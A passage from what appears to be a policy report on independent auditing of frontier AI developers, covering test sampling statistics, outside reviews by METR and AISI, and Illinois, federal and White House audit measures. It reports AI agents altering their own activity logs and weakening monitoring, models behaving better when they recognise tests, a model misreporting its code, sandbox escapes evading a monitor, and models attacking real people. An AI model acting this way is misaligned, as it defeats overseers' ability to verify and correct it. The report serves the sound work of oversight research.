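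The best protection is for the monitor to choose which results it sees. It can ask for a list of every test the company ran on a model, compare the list with records of computing use, and pick the results it wants to read in full. METR has also put written questions to developers. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A manager who would quietly leave out an awkward result may hesitate to lie when asked about it directly. But the monitor is still relying on the company's honesty, and the person answering may not know the facts.

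The monitor may also test a version of the model that differs from the one people use. METR (2026), for example, examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Comparing hashes of the tested and released weights would show whether they are identical, but not how much any difference matters. The monitor therefore has to repeat a sample of its tests on the released version, with the filters customers will have.

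Records written after an accident can mislead even when the people writing them are sincere, because people who know how a decision turned out may remember better reasons for it than they had. A note from 27 June would show what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the ExploitGym run continue, while an account from August might not. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Nightly hashes of the logs help reveal later changes to them, and separate interviews can uncover decisions that nobody wrote down.

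AI agents may tamper with records too. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found that agents running on its GPT-6 Astra model had tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. A monitor should still ask whether the agents it investigates can write to the logs it reads.

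### What a clean set of tests proves

Even with an honest developer and the right model, a monitor sees only a sample of the model's behaviour. Suppose that it sets 300 independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still possible at 95% confidence is the one that would give so clean a result only 5% of the time:

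(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures over a million uses. For any large number of clean tests, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
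| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

The calculation assumes that the monitor's 300 tasks resemble real use, as a random sample of the million would, but the monitor usually has to write them. Short tasks with a clear answer are the easiest to mark, while customers may leave an agent running for days on work that is hard to judge. If a model misbehaves only late in long tasks, 300 short ones will not reveal the problem, and the 1% limit will not apply to it. Deliberate misuse is even less like a random sample, because an attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it.

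The tests must also be independent of one another. If the monitor wrote 30 situations and reworded each ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings, the monitor has in effect run only 30 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 10%, or 100,000 failures in a million uses.

Finally, test results include only the failures that someone notices. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks. The automatic grader marked some attempts as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its work sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the code used different numbers from those the model had reported. If a grader misses half of all failures, a failure rate of 2% is still possible after 300 clean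 results.

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare events. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July, found a fourth in August, and then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four.

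A monitor looking for rare events should therefore search for warning signs, and use random samples mainly to estimate what the search misses. A search can still seem more complete than it is. Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police nineteen days after publishing this result. The earlier statement was still true because the tip was less serious than a break-in, but an official who had taken it to mean that nothing else had gone wrong would have been mistaken.

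### When a model recognises the test

The sampling calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that this assumption is getting weaker. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In another case, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a statement that evaluators were reading it.

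A model can say it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if tools for reading the model's internal workings link its awareness of a test to an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 on that measure, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. It criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing on how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, an official cannot tell how much to discount the safety results.

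Peralice's experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative, because they come from a couple of days' work and the comparison used a single artificial task. But if recognising a test generally reduced failures fivefold, a model that passed 300 tests without a failure could still fail about 5% of the time in ordinary use.

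A model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be asking. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be setting them. When that person seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that this was no longer visible in newer models.

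All this gives a monitor more reason to doubt good results than bad ones. Good behaviour may mean that the developer trained the model well, or only that the model recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when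 the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Monitors have relied on a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI's researchers tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not establish how often models do this without being asked.

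AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running software, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with no safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The program caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

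In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected. Monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

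Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access to deal with awareness that does not appear in a model's reasoning. Apollo warns that without it, governments may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit professionally from deeper access, but AISI's results support its argument. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, would instead sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. A monitor could reasonably use tests to look for future dangers and records of real use to check whether the tests gave a fair picture.

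### Findings that go out of date

Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Two monitors can therefore do very different work and describe it in the same terms. The terms used to report results also lack an agreed meaning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An official cannot compare that "low" with another company's unless both companies explain what probability they mean.

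Models also change faster than anyone can review them. METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on automated research on 6 March and published it on 8 May. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. METR published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. It advised readers to consult that assessment for METR's broader understanding.

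Tests also become less informative as models improve. By February, Opus 4.6 was scoring so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that Anthropic could no longer use them to judge how close the model was to automating AI research, and relied mainly on a staff survey instead. A monitor could use most of its time to write new tests, since the old ones would eventually measure very little, and keep a few old ones so that it could still show a trend from year to year.

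Some findings about a company's procedures stay true for longer than a model's test score. If a monitor discovers that nobody at a company is responsible for reading a certain type of alert, that will probably remain true through several models unless managers fix it. A short-staffed monitor may therefore get more lasting results from examining procedures than from testing models, even though a dangerous test result would attract more attention.

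### What outside reviews found in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's survey is the best-documented case of a developer overstating its evidence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was a less than 50% chance, so even if all 16 had chosen it, Anthropic couldn't have told whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

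Five employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

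METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research, so ruling out full automation was not enough. It nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and months of public use without credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

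METR's work also led to the discovery of the fourth break-in. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. A request from an outside monitor can expose a fault before the monitor has read anything.

Outside testers have caused problems themselves. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

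AISI disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how AISI designs them. By October, AISI was able to resume most of its work. A government that licenses private monitors should expect similar accidents, and could require the same precautions before a monitor handles a dangerous model.

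A monitor with good access may still be unable to settle a question. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its autumn assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Most of this record concerns one monitor, METR, and one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic appears so often partly because it shared private reports and let METR publish criticism, so the record does not show that its reports are worse than its competitors'. The record may also be incomplete, because Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of its February report. But METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked what happened to it.

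### The charge of false comfort

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. Officials may put off an inspection because an outsider has already examined the company, and the company can cite that examination to oppose stricter rules. Gyges makes this argument against the plan to place METR's staff inside Anthropic, and writes that presenting the plan as a meaningful check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight".

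Developers' summaries of outside work can add to the problem. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that the findings from METR's testing were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated research was low. An official who read only a one-sentence summary like this could easily miss a qualification such as the one METR made in November about the early warning threshold.

The usual reply is that imperfect checks still inform people and deter carelessness. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Of 100 developers, 20 are careless. A weak audit passes 12 of the careless developers and 76 of the 80 careful ones, so about 14% of those that pass (12 of 88) are careless, down from 20% before the audit. An official who knows this is slightly better informed. An official who treats every pass as proof of safety is worse off than before the audit, because the 12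 careless developers that passed will escape attention. A stricter audit that passed the same 76 careful developers but only two careless ones would lower the share to about 3%.

The weak audit is more useful when a developer fails it. Eight careless developers and four careful ones fail, so two thirds of those that fail are careless, and the government knows which developers to examine next. The prospect of failing may also persuade some developers to fix problems beforehand. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this effect depends on honest reporting, since plants cut their pollution after their auditors began reporting more truthfully.

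The objection that audits give false comfort is therefore strongest when passing one earns the developer a reward, such as protection from lawsuits or fewer inspections, or when the public learns only that a review took place. It is weaker against METR's published reviews, which contained criticism and stated their limits. A government can reasonably use a weak audit to decide what to investigate further, but should not relax other safeguards because a developer has passed one.

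### What an honest opinion can say

A monitor can report what it examined, what it found and how much the result depends on things it could not check, but it cannot honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. For example, AISI found that two recent Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones. It wrote that this was not enough to conclude that the models would never undermine such work, because they might have behaved differently after recognising the tests and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

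METR has developed other useful practices. In its review of the February report, it graded the reasoning and the presentation of evidence separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion, so readers could see that a claim might be correct even though the company had argued for it badly. METR also stated at the start of its report on four developers that, except where noted, the redactions removed no information important to its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues warned readers not to expect a full investigation by describing their October review of Anthropic's report as "relatively lightweight".

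Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that covers the scope of the audit, its level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. For the illustrative 300 tests, an honest opinion might read as follows:

- We tested this version of the model on these dates, with its filters off, on 300 independent tasks of the kinds listed.
- We saw no failures. On similar tasks, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%.
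- The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 40% of cases. We do not know whether this changed its behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher.
- The company chose the internal test results we read, and we could not check whether it had others.
- This opinion lapses if the company retrains the model, changes its filters or gives it new tools.

Such an opinion might frustrate a legislator, but it would help an official decide what to request next, such as the complete list of internal tests or records of real use. The monitor should be equally specific about bad results and say how often a failure occurred, under what conditions and how much harm it could do. If the developer has withheld so much that even these limited statements would mislead, the monitor should decline to give an opinion and explain why.

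## Laws, bills and pledges in the United States

An opinion like this helps a government only if someone is required to obtain it and an official has a right to read it. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. A bill in Congress would require such audits nationwide and add a stricter review for the largest companies. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

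A law can assign a monitor either a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework and the work done under it are enough to control the danger. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a rival sets its limit at 60%. If each releases a model that completes 50%, a compliance audit would fault the first company and pass the second, although their models did equally well on the tasks. The first company could also loosen its framework the next year and pass with the same model.

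METR's criticism of Anthropic's 16-person staff survey concerned adequacy, meaning whether the survey supported the conclusion. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic assessed the model and reported the result, but would have had no reason to ask that question. Governments usually need to know about adequacy most, but it is harder to judge than compliance, which an auditor can check largely from records.

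### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026, and it is now *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly). Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). State senator Mary Edly-Allen argued for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

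The audit requirement applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue would not need an audit, even if its model were equally powerful.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text printed before final passage, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. It also requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. The text does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether a joint business such as Accenture's with Anthropic would.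 Nobody licenses the auditors or repeats their work, so the incentives resemble those of Gujarat's old system, except that Illinois requires developers to publish the results.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The access clause does not mention interviews or computer systems. Yet the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Because it is hard to judge their authority from documents, an auditor could argue that interviews are necessary. The clause provides no way to settle a disagreement.

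The audit covers one section of the Act. That section requires a company to follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had hidden an incident from the state, unless hiding it also broke the company's framework.

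Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the developer only has to show them a redacted version. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. State officials are therefore entitled to little more than the public gets. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps during an investigation.

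A bad report carries no automatic penalty. But the Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor who described a developer's serious departure from its framework would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a lawsuit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, so the largest developers might worry more about publicity.

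The first audit results could take some time. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the late start helps by leaving about a year and a half to build up the expertise the audits will need.

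### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to describe their own work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' documents with the independent verification that Illinois has added. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Advocates pushed for compulsory audits in both states, but the requirement was dropped from both laws.

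The three laws are otherwise similar. Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. Illinois shortens this to 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

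Some state bills deal with the monitors themselves. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required people who carry out AI audits mandated by state law to enrol with a state agency, and would have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace but would not test their competence. An early version of California's SB 813 was closer to the licensed market that Fathom wants. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs).

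### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The most detailed American plan for third-party monitoring is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of it. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the two had circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June.

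The bill had not become law by early December 2026. At the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass the bill by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Like the Illinois measure, the bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It then sorts them by their revenue and AI development spending over the past three years, including affiliates. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. These tiers would include some companies that the Illinois measure does not cover, such as a laboratory that has spent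 $2 billion and had $60 million in revenue. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall into neither tier.

Every large developer would have to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. The clause repeats much of the Illinois text, including the bans on financial interests and on payment that depends on the audit's result. It gives auditors better access by expressly including staff and systems. It also makes a compliant safety framework more likely to be adequate, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those rules required every developer to set a defensible limit on hacking ability, the company with the 60% limit might no longer pass.

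Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess adequacy continuously, including risks from models used only inside the company. Licence applicants would submit a plan covering their tests and methods, staff qualifications, subcontractors and how they would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

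The developer would choose its IVO from those with licences. The bill leaves payment and most rules on conflicts of interest to regulations. It does not define independence from the industry, so it is unclear whether an IVO whose whole income came from AI developers would qualify as independent. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the regulations took the full 180 days and the first licence followed at once, developers would have about 18 months from enactment to retain an IVO.

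The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This rule would give IVOs a strong reason to report faults, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness so that they can later point to the right one.

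The main threat to an IVO would be losing its licence, because the bill gives licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Developers get no such immunity, so the bill avoids the worst incentive in some IVO proposals, which would reward a developer for finding a lenient IVO.

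### When is risk mitigation adequate?

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels high enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The definition could allow a good deal of danger. Suppose that an IVO expects a model to produce benefits worth $200 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. These figures are illustrative. If the IVO simply compares expected values, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe *p* satisfies:

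*p* × $10 trillion < $200 billion, so *p* < 0.02

The developer would therefore pass with a 1% chance of catastrophe, even if it left out a cheap safeguard that could halve that chance. The standard compares total benefits with total risk and does not require every worthwhile precaution. An IVO would have trouble estimating either the benefits or the risk. The developer would probably supply the forecast of benefits, and even 300 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

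The Under Secretary could make the standard stricter through the minimum requirements for assessments. Without such rules, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same company because they placed different values on a new medicine or the loss of a city.

### Reports and access under the bill

An IVO could ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems at any time. The developer could impose security rules only if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so officials could see when the developer had restricted it.

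The IVO would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion. If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings. The bill would therefore allow re-checks like those in Gujarat's reformed system, but it does not require them.

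Several clauses about redaction determine how much the government would see, and they are fairly clear for the IVO's work. The IVO would submit its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to edit the official copy. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also demand the unredacted report and the supporting material.

The bill's rules on who can see the compliance audit are more confusing. One clause requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy, and another gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to a redacted version on request. But a general clause requires a developer that publishes anything with redactions under that section of the bill to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Since the developer must publish the audit report, the general clause should apply to it. A developer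 could argue that the specific clauses about audits take priority. Congress could prevent this argument by adding the word "unredacted" to the audit clause.

| Reader | Compliance audit report | IVO assessment report |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary | Redacted copy; probably an unredacted one too | Full report, at the same time as the developer |
| US attorney general | Redacted copy | Redacted copy; full report on request |
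| State attorneys general who opt in | Redacted copy | Redacted copy; the clauses conflict on whether they also get the full report |
| Public | Summary and redacted copy | Summary and redacted copy |

If state attorneys general considered a redaction in an IVO report too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it and would get a decision within 30 days. The bill provides no similar procedure for the compliance audit. It also exempts IVO reports from federal public-records requests. Each year, Congress would receive figures on incidents, with the companies' names removed, and a study of the IVO market by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

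### From a bad finding to an emergency order

A developer that broke its own framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A 100-day violation could bring a penalty of up to $100 million, far more than Illinois could impose for a single violation.

The consequences of failing an adequacy assessment are less certain. The bill lists penalties for refusing access, failing to retain an IVO, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts, but none for rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer could receive an unfavourable opinion, report truthfully that it did not intend to make the changes, and carry on. The Under Secretary might close this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the bill does not specify whether those regulations would bind the developer or only the IVO.

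If an IVO decided that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model, in the following steps:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must first offer the developer a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
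2. The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The order normally lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings based on the current facts.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A court could review a final order, but until one was issued it could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

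In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents reached the open internet on 8 July and began compromising Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An IVO that recognised the danger immediately but took its full 72 hours would have referred the matter on the day the break-in began. It might also have concluded that it had no duty to refer it, because the duty applies to a catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

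The bill's separate rule on incident reports might have worked better. It requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt, whereas the Illinois definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that the agents had taken over an internal software library. If that counted as a loss of control, the company's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI's staff might have judged that they had already contained the problem.

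### Whether federal law should replace state law

The FRONTIER Act includes a preemption clause that would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. A voluntary certification scheme might also be allowed, because it would not impose obligations on developers.

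Supporters of preemption usually argue that different rules in each state waste effort and confuse companies. So far the states have differed little, since Illinois built on the same template as California and New York. But Illinois added an audit requirement within a year of California's law, and other states could add incompatible audit requirements. One federal audit would make better use of the few qualified auditors than several state audits of the same company. In June, OpenAI proposed a compromise called "reverse federalism", which, as Khan describes it, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

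Opponents can reply that states have already passed laws, while the federal proposal is still a bill. The audit clause in the FRONTIER Act closely follows the wording of the Illinois law it would displace, which suggests that Congress benefits from letting states try rules first. The bill would also concentrate power in one department. CAISI, which is part of that department, has already had to stop publishing its assessments. If a future Under Secretary approved weak IVOs or ignored their reports, states could no longer respond by requiring their own audits. They could still sue developers for breaking the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

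The bill sets no separate starting date for preemption, so state duties could end the day the bill is enacted. Developers would have up to a year before they needed a federal framework, and the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. During that time, some of the most important duties might be unenforceable at both the state and federal levels. Delaying preemption until the federal duties began would solve this.

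Some protections would also become weaker. Illinois forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. The federal ban would cover only statements in the reports on new models, and only if the developer knows they are false or misleading. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better training methods made dangerous models possible with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring their developers under the law.

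### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Most people call it the White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page document that formalises self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding".

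The companies promised four layers of checks, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. It will also engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls operate as intended. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports.

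The accord originally had no deadlines, but members of the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will check.

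The third layer concerns compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control was operating as the company intended. The four layers do not specify which records or models the auditor may examine, or what makes the auditor independent. Reports go to a committee of the company's board, not to a government official. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow task and receive its report two years later without breaking the commitment.

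OpenAI and Anthropic may need to do little new under the accord, because both already work with outside evaluators and it allows an evaluator in place of an auditor. The accord could make more difference at SpaceX and Nvidia, which were not among the four developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

Existing state law may give the promises some force. California and Illinois forbid large developers from misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed that an audit had found no problems could face a lawsuit, even though the accord has no penalties. A company that failed to hire an auditor and admitted it would not face a lawsuit under those laws.

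### The measures compared

The table omits California and New York because neither requires an outside monitor. Every measure except the accord also applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Measure | Developers covered | Who chooses and pays | What the monitor may see | Who gets the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Developer | Necessary materials, unredacted | Public and state, both redacted | State may sue: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
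| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Developer | Necessary records, staff and systems | Public and officials, redacted; Under Secretary probably in full | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework |
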